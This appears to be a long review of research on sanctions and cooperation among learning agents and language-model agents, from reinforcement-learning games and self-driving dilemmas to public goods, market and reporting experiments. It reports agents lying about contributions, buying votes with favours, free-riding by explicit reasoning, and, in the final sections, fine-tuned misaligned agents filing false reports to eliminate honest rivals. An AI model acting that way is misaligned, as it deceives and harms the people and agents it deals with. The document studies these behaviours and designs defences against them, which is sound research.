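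Total rewards in both games were higher than with ordinary learning agents, even after counting the losses from sanctions. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour covered more than half of the berry patches on average. The number of zaps stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Clean Up, so the gain must have come from using them differently. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents that planted the wrong colour or nothing became more likely to be zapped than those that planted the most common colour.

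The method strengthens whatever pattern of sanctions arises first, good or bad. If agents start out planting blue berries and zapping free-riders, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, and the group may settle on the one colour that nobody prefers, as happened in several runs.

The norms were also fragile. The researchers had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps, because otherwise total reward rose early and then fell back. They are not sure why, but one possibility is that once an offence becomes rare, the classifier no longer gets examples of it and stops predicting that the group disapproves. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had observed themselves still did better than ordinary agents, but not as well as agents with the full public record.

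Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that human drivers and self-driving cars could sanction one another by honking or leaving one-star reviews. Cars could record these sanctions in a shared database and learn local customs from them, such as how driving differs between cities. Honking and bad reviews endanger people much less than blocking a bridge does, and they let humans help set the norms.

But honks are a poor record of what a community thinks is wrong. Drivers also honk to warn of danger, though Vinitsky and colleagues point out that people can usually tell a warning from disapproval by the context. Honks made out of impatience would be harder to filter out. In the simulations, agents sometimes zapped others to get to a berry first, and those zaps entered the record along with the rest. On a road, some drivers honk at a car that has stopped for a pedestrian. If enough drivers did this,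 cars trained on the record could learn that the community disapproves of caution and start honking at careful drivers.

### Should the victim punish, or a bystander?

The most thorough comparison of different kinds of punishment is *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2025). Dasgupta and Musolesi trained groups of five agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent had separate neural networks for playing the game, deciding whether to punish and, in some groups, choosing a partner. Agents kept the same partner for an episode of ten rounds, and training lasted 2,000 episodes. They repeated every experiment 20 times.

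In some groups, the two players could punish each other after each round (direct punishment). In others, randomly chosen outsiders could punish them (third-party punishment), and a third set of groups had both. The researchers ran each arrangement with random partners and with partner selection, for a total of six combinations.

Every agent also had a public reputation score. An agent's score rose by 1 when it cooperated and by 2 when it punished a defector, and fell by 1 when it defected and by 3 when it punished a cooperator. Agents that could select a partner saw everyone's score before choosing. In groups with third-party punishment, agents also saw their own and their partner's scores when deciding whether to cooperate. In preliminary tests, this information helped those groups but not groups with direct punishment alone. Showing the scores to agents that were deciding whether to punish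 made cooperation worse in these tests. Reputation without punishment or partner selection did not produce cooperation.

An agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. In one version of the experiment, an agent that punished a defector got 7 points back, for a net loss of 3. The researchers hoped that a better reputation, and the partners it attracted, would make up for this loss, but they did not. None of the groups learned to punish or to cooperate.

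In the other version, an agent that punished a defector got 12 points back, a net gain of 2. All six combinations then reached high levels of cooperation. The table compares them but omits partner selection, which made less difference.

| Who could punish | Cooperation | Total reward at the end | Punishment of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two players | High, but lowest of the three | Highest | Common early on, then almost none |
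| Outsiders | Higher | Middle | Continued to the end |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest | Continued to the end, with twice as many opportunities |

The group that cooperated most therefore earned least. The size of the sanctions explains much of this. When an agent punishes a defector, it gains 2 points and the target loses 3, so the group loses 1 point. When it punishes a cooperator, it loses 10 and the target loses 3, so the group loses 13. A few punishments of cooperators can cancel the gains from a good deal of cooperation.

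The three arrangements also differed in when agents learned to punish only defectors. Under direct punishment, agents often punished cooperators at first, and most agents defected for about the first 350 episodes. With so many defectors to practice on, they learned to punish only them, and cooperation then rose quickly. As defectors became rare, so did punishment, and the remaining defectors had less reason to change.

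At first, outsiders chose more accurately whom to punish, so cooperation spread sooner. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that it may have spread too soon, before every agent had met enough defectors to learn whom to punish. They discuss an earlier experiment by Köster and colleagues that points to a possible remedy. Agents that gathered berries punished each other unfairly less often when the game included "silly rules", which hurt nobody when broken, because the extra rules made it easier to learn how enforcement works. On the road, this remedy would mean sanctioning drivers for harmless behaviour to give cars practice at enforcement.

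Under direct punishment, partner selection made cooperation slightly higher and steadier, because agents learned to choose cooperators almost every time and came to favour those that punished defectors. Under third-party punishment, partner selection slightly slowed learning.

Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that partner selection and reputation cannot solve the second-order free-rider problem among learning agents. But their design may have made selection look weaker than it is, because an agent could not refuse a partner that chose it. Even the worst defector could pick a cooperator at the start of each episode and exploit it for ten rounds. Outside the experiment, taxi passengers, shops and websites can usually refuse a bad partner.

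The punisher's profit of 2 points also needs a source. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare it to legal systems that let an enforcer take the offender's property, but the target loses only 3 points and the punisher receives 12, so someone else would have to supply the other 9. If the reward is just a number that the designer adds during training, like Vinitsky's bonus, nobody has to supply it, but the punisher still gives up 10 points' worth of time or money whenever it acts. The finding that agents learn to punish when a designer makes punishment profitable is much weaker than a finding that punishment emerges by itself.

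### Cycles and tipping points

Even when agents have a reason to punish, cooperation may not last. In *Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback*, Wang, Song and colleagues analyse a mathematical model with two large populations. Members of one play a public goods game, while members of the other watch and may punish those who contribute nothing. Strategies spread when they earn more than average.

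Let x be the share of players that cooperate and y the share of watchers that punish. A cooperator gives up k by contributing, after counting its own share of the benefit, and a punished defector pays a fine f. In simplified notation, the model is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f y − k)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)[g_C x + g_D (1 − x)].

The first equation means that cooperation spreads whenever the expected fine, f y, is larger than k. In the first section's public goods game, a player who contributes 20 tokens gives up 12, so with a fine of 24, cooperation would spread if more than half of the watchers punished.

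In the second equation, g_C is the advantage of being a punisher over not being one when the watched player cooperates, and g_D is that advantage when the watched player defects. g_D already includes the payoff a punisher loses by punishing. A punisher might gain even among cooperators if others admire people who are ready to enforce the rules, or lose if keeping watch takes effort. The signs of g_C and g_D determine what happens in the long run.

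| Among cooperators (g_C) | Among defectors (g_D) | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Punishers do better | Punishers do better | Everyone cooperates and all watchers punish |
| Punishers do better | Punishers do worse | Either that or no cooperation and no punishment, depending on the starting point |
| Punishers do worse | Punishers do better | Cooperation and punishment rise and fall for ever |
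| Punishers do worse | Punishers do worse | Cooperation and punishment both die out |

The cycles arise because, when many watchers punish, players cooperate and being a punisher is no longer worthwhile. Watchers then stop punishing, defection returns, and punishing becomes worthwhile again. Dasgupta and Musolesi saw small swings of this kind under direct punishment with random partners, where bursts of free-riding followed periods of cooperation.

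A cycle may be more dangerous than a steady rate of bullying with the same average. If bullying on a road almost disappeared for some months and then became common, the accidents would be concentrated in the bad months, after drivers had got used to being treated well. In the case with two possible results, a temporary disturbance, such as a software fault that stops cars from punishing for a week, could move the system from full cooperation to none.

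Wang and colleagues reproduced these patterns in simulations of small populations, so the patterns do not depend on infinitely large populations. But the model keeps g_C and g_D fixed, and its watchers can punish only defectors. The researchers leave antisocial punishment to future work and note that it could prevent cooperation and punishment from emerging together.

### Simulated driving dilemmas

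A first step toward using the same learning methods for cars is to find out where selfish learning would cause trouble. Chen, Li and Di (2023), in *Social Learning for Sequential Driving Dilemmas*, trained simulated autonomous vehicles in two situations and then worked out which game the vehicles were playing. They call a situation a sequential driving dilemma if it involves a series of decisions, such as when to stop and when to go, and its overall payoffs form a social dilemma.

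Each vehicle learns two policies. Its reward at each step is

(1 − w) × (reward for its own action) + w × (reward for a desirable social outcome),

where the first part is mainly a penalty for time spent travelling and the second might be a reward for avoiding a crash. The cooperative policy uses a larger w than the defecting one, so defecting here means caring less about the social outcome. This is a more flexible definition than a list of forbidden manoeuvres, but it depends on the weights that the researchers choose.

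In "social learning", the program repeatedly draws two vehicles at random from a pool, so each vehicle learns from a changing set of opponents. Each picks one of its two policies, and both learn from the outcome. After training, the researchers run all four pairings of cooperative and defecting policies at the intersection, 1,000 times each. They use the average payoffs as the values of T, R, P and S to identify the game.

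At an intersection without traffic lights, where vehicles could only go or stop, some starting positions led to a prisoner's dilemma, so crossing aggressively was the better choice even against another aggressive vehicle. On a two-lane highway, where vehicles earned a reward for forming a platoon (a group that travels closely together), there was no dilemma because cooperating was the better choice whether or not others cooperated.

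The intersection result is surprising because a crash is supposed to be the worst outcome, and if it were bad enough, the game would be chicken. The simulated crash penalty may have been small compared with the time lost by waiting, or the aggressive vehicles may have learned to avoid most crashes. Whether the game is chicken matters for punishment, because a threat to answer defection with defection is much harder to believe in chicken.

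The highway result is largely due to the study's design, because the researchers rewarded vehicles for joining a platoon and vehicles had little to gain by staying out of one. The result does not suggest that merging or tailgating poses no dilemmas.

Social learning in these experiments reveals dilemmas, but the vehicles cannot sanction one another, and training does not lead them out of the prisoner's dilemma at the intersection. Chen and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such results to decide where incentives are needed, and they propose studying payments between vehicles. They also acknowledge that real vehicles choose among continuous speeds and distances and meet many more road users.

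### From simulation to the road

All these agents could punish without hurting anyone outside the game. A zapped agent in Clean Up stands still for 25 steps, but a car stopped on a road could delay its passengers, the traffic behind it or an ambulance. Schmid's fines move reward from one agent to another. A car cannot take 2 points from the driver in front, so on a road such a fine would have to come from a body that can collect money.

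The agents also had nearly perfect information. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents saw exactly what others had just done, and the reputation scores were always complete and honest. Suppose instead that an agent's sensors detect 99% of defections but mistake 1% of cooperative moves for defection. If the agent gains 2 points for punishing a defector and loses 10 for punishing a cooperator, punishing raises its expected score only when it is at least 83% sure that the target defected. When one move in ten is a defection, a reported defection is real about 92% of the time, so the agent should punish. When defections fall below about 5% of moves, too many of the reports are false, and a self-interested agent should stop punishing.

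Sensor errors would therefore limit how far such agents could reduce defection. The designer could reduce it further by offering a larger reward, but agents would then punish more innocent targets. This calculation also assumes that someone eventually finds out who was innocent. If the reward went to every agent that punished an apparent defector, agents would have no reason to avoid punishing innocent targets.

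Learning is also slow. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's groups of five, cooperation under direct punishment began to rise sharply after about 350 episodes, or at least 3,500 rounds for each agent. A driver who met one of four familiar cars at a bridge twice a day would need almost five years to play that many rounds. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis could reach that number in two days by pooling its experience, but the human drivers it met would not be pooling theirs. The simulated agents were also all built alike, whereas people and software from rival companies share a road.

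Exploration is the hardest part of this training to apply to road traffic. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents made about 89% of their choices at random at the start of training, and the networks that decided whether to punish never explored less than 20% of the time. Schmid's agents began by choosing entirely at random. A car that learned this way would sometimes block or brake in front of drivers who had done nothing wrong, because it would be trying actions at random. Vinitsky and colleagues consider it an advantage that their agents can learn while in use, without a simulator, but in traffic those early mistakes would involve real people.

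A company could limit the car to safe punishments while it learns, so that a random choice would at worst lead to an unnecessary honk or a refusal to let someone merge. It could instead train the car entirely in a simulator and stop its learning before it reached the road. The car would then punish too much or too little wherever real drivers react differently from simulated ones. If drivers later found a way around its punishments, it could not adapt until the company retrained it.

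## Do language-model agents punish free-riders, and does it help?

The agents in the last section learned from the rewards of a single game. A large language model learns mainly by predicting text, most of it written by people, and an agent built on one can play a game without practice. A researcher describes the rules in a prompt, and the model replies with a move and often the reasons for it. Because people write a great deal about resenting cheats, a language model might have learned a tendency to punish that other artificial agents lack. It might equally have learned the textbook argument that punishing strangers wastes money.

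### Choosing a group with sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the 2006 experiment in which people chose between playing with and without sanctions. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The researchers multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, agents could then spend up to 20 further tokens on other members. Each token spent either took three tokens from a member or gave that member one. Agents earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

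The agents could not talk to each other, and the researchers shuffled the agents' labels every round, so no agent could build a reputation. The prompt gave the rules and recent results but no goal.

The researchers compared four conventional language models with OpenAI's early "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They ran the games in early 2025. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the results are not a guide to current systems.

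| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
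| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

Every conventional model contributed more than every reasoning model. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini's contributions fell towards zero over the game, while o3-mini at low and medium effort gave about 10 tokens whatever the others did.

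The agents explained their free-riding bluntly. In one example, o1-mini, having joined the group without sanctions, reasoned that nothing there enforced cooperation, that the others had been giving about 10 tokens, and that giving none would maximise its own payoff. Agents whose cooperation declined appealed to game-theoretic equilibrium 32 percentage points more often than agents whose cooperation grew, and openly argued for free-riding 28 points more often. They were also more likely to mention avoiding complexity. These figures rely on another language model's sorting of the explanations, and an agent's stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

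Punishment played a small part in the agents' cooperation. People in the 2006 experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, whereas all nine versions in the table rewarded more often than they punished. GPT-4o hardly punished at all and still contributed 13.7 tokens. The possibility of punishment may still have mattered. Agents in the main experiment could always join a group with sanctions, so the results don't show what they would have contributed if no such group had existed.

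Where agents did punish, punishment may have lowered their earnings. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four tokens, one spent by the punisher and three taken from the target. Without punishment, agents that contribute an average of c tokens each earn an average of 40 + 0.6c per round. At the average contribution of o3-mini at high effort, that would be 47.5 tokens. It actually earned 37.0, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished, though this comes from a single run.

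### The same game with and without punishment

A direct test needs the same agents to play the same game with and without punishment. In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, independent researcher Teo (2026) ran this test on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of openly available models. The models ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and played the four-person, ten-round game that Herrmann and colleagues had given to students.

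In the human experiments that Teo cites, the option to punish raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. In the language models, it lowered contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Without punishment, the models gave between 8.0 and 15.6 tokens, more than people did. This left them less room to improve, but it does not explain why their contributions fell.

The models were inconsistent in whom they punished. At three sizes, the agents that contributed most received the most punishment, but the largest model punished low contributors more, as most people do. The punishment an agent received in one round had almost no connection with the punishment it dealt in the next (correlations between −0.13 and 0.12), so the punishment of high contributors did not look like the revenge that Herrmann and colleagues suspected in people.

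Teo then renamed the sanction, called a "deduction" in the main results, without changing its effects. The table shows average contributions in the final round.

| Model size | No sanction | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
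| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

No label consistently raised or lowered contributions, and contributions were highest under the harshest label, "punishment", at three of the four model sizes. Teo concludes that contributions fell because of what the sanction costs, not what it is called. The table only weakly supports this, since changing the label often made more difference than adding the sanction. At 14 billion parameters, agents gave 4.8 fewer tokens under "points" than under "punishment", while the original deduction had lowered contributions by only 2.2. At 7 billion, agents that could charge each other "fees" gave slightly more than agents with no sanction.

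A more serious doubt is that the agents in Teo's experiment may not have known, when choosing contributions, that they could be punished. The prompts for that choice in the appendix don't mention punishment, and the prompt for choosing whom to punish lists only the current round's contributions. If the agents saw nothing else, they could not have anticipated punishment and could have noticed it only from lower earnings. The experiment would then find neither deterrence nor revenge, however the models were inclined to behave.

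### Paying to punish in a market

Agents have more choices in a market than in a public goods game, where they can do little except contribute and punish. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) put 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3 in a simulated market. Each agent could make one of three goods, losing 1 point per unit, and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two, so it had to barter. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or defect by taking the goods and delivering nothing. The researchers told the agents that they owed each other no loyalty and should maximise only their own total points.

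The agents could talk to each other in all eight conditions, and in seven of them the researchers added one other mechanism. Each market ran for 200 rounds. From round 51, the researchers introduced programs that always defected, until these made up nearly half of the traders.

| Mechanism | How it worked | Average total for an honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program completed any trade that both sides handed to it | 1,556 |
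| Rewiring | Agents could drop trading partners and ask for new ones | 1,352 |
| Governance | A program warned, fined and then suspended offenders | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Nothing added | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Agents could sign binding agreements with a penalty of 6 points for breach | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone could see a score for each agent's past conduct | 1,105 |
| Complaints | Agents could pay 1 point to bring a defector before an adjudicator | 852 |
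| Costly sanctions | Agents could spend 1 point to take 3 from anyone | 685 |

The market with costly sanctions came last, 43% below the market in which agents could only talk. Ng and Shen attribute this to second-order free-riding, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because a market in which nobody punished should have done about as well as the one with communication only. The sanctions market was already far behind in the first 50 rounds (189 points compared with 318), before the defecting programs arrived. The agents may have punished, at a total loss of 4 points for each point spent, or the option to punish may have distracted them from trading or made them wary of it.

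Each condition had only one run, so small differences in the table mean little. In a later test of mediation, the researchers replaced the simple defectors with language-model saboteurs, and honest agents ended up 14% better off, which suggests that totals can vary by about this much by chance or for unexpected reasons. The most damaging of the six sabotage strategies, which mixed true facts with misleading claims about honest traders, lowered the total by 13%. The gap between sanctions and the other conditions is much larger than either change, but the result still needs to be replicated.

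The more successful mechanisms limited what a defector could take. Mediation made defection impossible in the trades it covered, about 58% of the total, and rewiring let victims drop their connections to defectors. Neither required an honest agent to give up points to punish someone.

### Putting one agent in charge

If each agent leaves punishment to the others, the group could assign it to one agent. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues tested this in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), using a 20-round public goods game with five agents, each told to maximise its own earnings. Only one agent, the manager, could see what each member had contributed. It could spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment and up to 10 on rewards. Each token came out of the manager's own earnings and lowered or raised the target's by three. Depending on the condition, the manager was permanent,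 changed every round, or was elected every five rounds.

In groups of only Grok 3 agents, agents contributed in 16% of turns without a manager and 100% with one. In groups of only Qwen Plus agents, the figure rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, depending on the type of manager. Qwen Plus agents kept lying when they had a manager, and 13% to 33% of their promises did not match what they gave.

But only the groups with managers could communicate. When Seyedin and colleagues let agents communicate without a manager, Grok's rate rose from 4.5% to 95% and Qwen's reached 62%. The manager may therefore have added about five points for Grok and little or nothing for Qwen. The figures also vary a lot between runs. With neither a manager nor communication, Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96% of turns in one experiment and 55.5% in another.

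Mixed groups allow a fairer comparison, because their agents could communicate with or without a manager. With five different models and an elected manager, agents contributed in 99% to 100% of turns. Without the manager, the rate fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mixture that included Qwen, and by half a point in the one that did not. When Qwen and Grok were both present, they drifted towards contributing nothing by the last round. But a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent maintained 99.5% cooperation without a manager. A manager therefore seems to help when a group has more than one likely defector, although managers could reward as well as punish, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

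These percentages count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% without a manager while giving an average of 10 of its 20 tokens.

Giving one agent the power to punish also gave agents a reason to compete for that role. Claude and Qwen were already privately offering favours for votes, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began doing so when the manager received a salary of 5 tokens a round. Voters rarely replaced the manager. They did so in none of the 27 elections in groups running a single model, and in 4 of the 48 elections in mixed groups.

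### How retaliation compares with contracts and mediators

The simplest sanction is to stop cooperating with a defector, which requires only that agents meet again. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this sanction with other ways of supporting cooperation. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in every pairing, or every group of three where the game needed it. They told each agent to maximise its own points.

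The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In this trust game, both players choose at once, and only the player who receives an investment can gain by defecting against a cooperator. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller does better by slightly undercutting the other, and this reasoning leads both down to 2.

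When agents played once with no mechanism, the five more recent models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, released in 2024, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode about 80% of the time.

The researchers then added each of four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** agents kept the same partners, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and saw the last three rounds.
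- **Reputation:** agents met new partners each round and saw what those partners had recently done.
- **Mediation:** agents could let a program choose for them, under rules that they had proposed and voted on.
- **Contracts:** agents proposed, voted on and signed agreements to pay each other depending on what they did.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% is what agents earn if all defect and 100% is what they earn if all cooperate.

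| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Repetition, which depends on the threat of retaliation, came third. In theory it could have supported full cooperation in all four games, because the chance of another round was 80%. By the earlier formula for permanent punishment, retaliation deters defection if that chance is at least 25% in the traveller's dilemma, 50% in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 62.5% in the trust game. Yet repetition worked best in the trust game, which has the highest threshold, and more than twice as well in the prisoner's dilemma as in the public goods game,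 although their thresholds are the same.

The number of players may explain part of this, since withholding a contribution in the public goods game also hurts the third player. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen also often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, before any other player had defected. When Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round between 70% and 90% in the prisoner's dilemma, repetition worked about equally well at each probability. Dal Bó's human participants, in contrast, responded to the prospect of future rounds much as theory predicts.

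Reputation did even worse. Agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so agents gained little from a good record. Giving agents additional information about their partners' earlier partners lowered the average from 32% to 23%.

A contract can include a punishment, so the success of contracts does not show that punishment is useless. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract requiring anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay the victim 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does.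 The payment works like a fine, but it does not destroy any points. A mediator can do something similar by cooperating for everyone if all players delegate to it, and defecting for those who delegated if anyone does not. In both cases, a program carries out the punishment immediately, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether to impose it.

Repetition looked much more effective when the researchers simulated users gradually switching to whichever models earned most. Average payoffs rose to at least 99% of the cooperative level under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to 2% without a mechanism. Retaliation may therefore look weak in the table largely because capable models were mixed with ones that play badly.

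Contracts were the best mechanism in CoopEval's small games, but they did slightly worse than communication alone in Ng and Shen's market, where agents had to use them hundreds of times. Agents in CoopEval chose one agreement and then played. In the market, they had to negotiate a separate contract for each trade, and many proposals expired or were refused. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due, despite the penalty.

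### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to give conflicting evidence about how selfish language models are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to maximise its own earnings in both, but it almost always defected in CoopEval without a mechanism to support cooperation, and contributed in every turn of Seyedin's game without a manager. The main difference is that Seyedin's agents stayed together for 20 rounds, so they could retaliate by withholding contributions even without a manager, while CoopEval's baseline was a single round. Seyedin and colleagues also counted partial contributions as cooperation.

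Differences in the agents' instructions also make the studies harder to compare. An agent told to maximise its own points in a one-off prisoner's dilemma is following its instructions well when it defects, so its defection is little evidence of how the same model would act for a user who also cared about other people. Guzman Piedrahita's agents had no stated goal, so their contributions are better evidence of the models' default behaviour. Wording may matter less for some models, however. In Teo's experiments, describing the game as a competition and asking agents to maximise their own earnings had no significant effect on average, though larger models gave less.

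In CoopEval, GPT-4o cooperated far more than the newer models given identical prompts. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had linked the decline in cooperation to reasoning, but in CoopEval recent models that did not reason before answering defected too. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models. Newer models have since replaced the ones in all five studies, so these results cannot show whether the trend has continued.

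The evidence on punishment itself is limited, despite the number of experiments. CoopEval did not let agents give up some of their own payoff to punish others. Of the experiments that did, none clearly shows that voluntary punishment by peers makes language-model agents more cooperative, and the market study suggests that it can do a lot of harm. Results are more encouraging in groups with a manager, but communication and rewards may explain much of the benefit there.

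None of these agents could hurt anyone, and it is hard to say how real stakes would change their behavior. A model trained to avoid injuring people might refuse to punish at all if the sanction meant blocking a road. An agent told to finish a delivery on time might treat a blockade as just another way to get past a rival. Teo's agents changed their contributions by several tokens when only the name of the sanction changed, so their behavior in a token game is a poor guide to what they would do with brakes or a power switch. The researchers also supplied the punishments, at a fixed price and with a fixed effect. An agent with access to real equipment would have to work out how to punish, and no rule would limit the damage as the game's three-token limit did.

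## What happens when agents misuse the power to sanction?

Many websites let users report one another for breaking the rules, and a platform for AI agents could do the same. Reporting takes almost no effort and the platform carries out the sanction, so agents have little reason to leave reporting to others. But an agent can file a false report to get rid of a competitor. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested whether agents built on language models file such reports and how a platform could resist them.

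### Agents that can report their rivals

The agents competed in three simulations, each lasting up to 15 rounds.

| Simulation | What the agents did | How they earned reward | Rules adapted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 16, 32 or 64 agents each advertised a product on social media | One point for each vote from 64 simulated users, who could each choose one post | Meta's advertising policies |
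| Chatbots | 16, 32 or 64 agents met in pairs and answered the same request | One point for winning the votes of most of five simulated users | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishery | 4 to 20 agents caught up to 100 fish each per round from a lake that could hold 3,000 | One point for each fish | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |

Half of the agents were compliant and half were misaligned, meaning they were likely to break the rules. Ye and Steinhardt made misaligned agents in two ways. In some simulations, they fine-tuned a model (gave it further training) on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with marketing, chatbots or fish. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. In others, they used a prompt. The mildest told the agents to win at all costs, a stronger one hinted at abusing reports, and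 the strongest explicitly told them to use reports as a weapon.

Every agent knew the rules and could report any other agent. Under the simplest mechanism, called Naive, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported, and a removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the simulation. The platform announced removals but did not reveal who had filed the reports.

### When a false report pays

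In the marketing and chatbot simulations, reports from fine-tuned misaligned agents were false much more often than reports from compliant agents. Under Naive, the platform removed compliant agents almost as fast as misaligned ones. Only misaligned agents wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate competitors, although their fine-tuning had included nothing about reports.

In the marketing simulation, agents have an incentive to remove rivals whether or not those rivals follow the rules. With 16 agents and 64 votes, each agent gets four votes on average, and removing any one of them raises the average for the rest to about 4.3. A chatbot also gains when a strong rival is removed, however honest that rival was.

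In the fishery, it matters more whom an agent removes. A lake with P fish gains 0.3 × P × (1 − P/3,000) fish each round, up to a maximum of 225 when P is 1,500. If 20 agents share those 225 equally, each can take about 11 a round without shrinking the stock. One agent that takes 100 uses up almost half of the new fish. Removing that agent saves nine times as many fish as removing a careful one, and may prevent a collapse that would end fishing for everyone. The fine-tuned misaligned agents mostly filed accurate reports here, and Naive removed misaligned agents faster than compliant ones.

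Incentives don't fully explain false reporting, though. Removing a careful fisher still leaves a few more fish for the others, and agents prompted to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishery that most of the agents were gone within three rounds. False reporting also changed little when the number of marketing agents rose from 16 to 64, although each removal then gave the remaining agents a much smaller gain. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that agents may abuse reports whenever they can, or that current models cannot adjust their strategy to the amount of competition.

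The fine-tuned agents behaved similarly when the researchers used a different base model. But another language model labeled the reports as true or false, and it tended to miss violations that a stronger judge caught. Some of the reports counted as false may therefore have been accurate.

### Making false reports less effective

Ye and Steinhardt compared Naive with four other mechanisms. Under Checked, a small language model acts as a verifier by reviewing the accused agent's last three rounds, and the platform removes the agent only if the verifier finds a clear violation. This filters out many false reports, but a false reporter loses nothing when a report fails and can try again in the next round. If the verifier wrongly upholds 5% of false reports and its errors are independent, a rival that reports an innocent agent in all 15 rounds has a 54% chance of getting it removed.

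Backfire adds a penalty for the reporter. If the verifier rejects a report, the platform removes the agent that filed it. This stops repeated false reports, but an honest agent that makes one mistake gets the same penalty as a saboteur.

RepVote keeps a reliability score for each agent instead. If the verifier has upheld v of an agent's reports and rejected f of them, the score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

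A new agent therefore starts at 2/3. The platform handles reports in four steps:

1. When an agent files a report, the platform adds the reporter's score to a suspicion total for the accused agent.
2. If the total is below 2/3, nothing happens yet.
3. Once the total reaches 2/3, the verifier checks the accused agent, and the platform removes it if the verifier upholds the accusation.
4. The platform then updates the score of every agent whose report contributed, and sets the suspicion total back to zero.

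One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. An agent with a poor record needs support from other reporters, or has to report the same target again in later rounds.

The weakness of RepVote is that agents can easily make up for false reports with true ones. Two upheld reports for every rejected one keep the score at 2/3, so an agent could report two real offenders and then use its good name against an innocent rival. EscRepVote makes this much harder. The first rejected report adds 3 to the bottom of the fraction, the second adds 6, the third adds 9, and so on:

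(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

The table follows one agent that alternates between true and false reports. It assumes that the verifier checks every report and always judges correctly.

| Latest report | Score under RepVote | Score under EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| True | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| False | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| True | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| False | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| True | 0.63 | 0.33 |
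| False | 0.56 | 0.21 |

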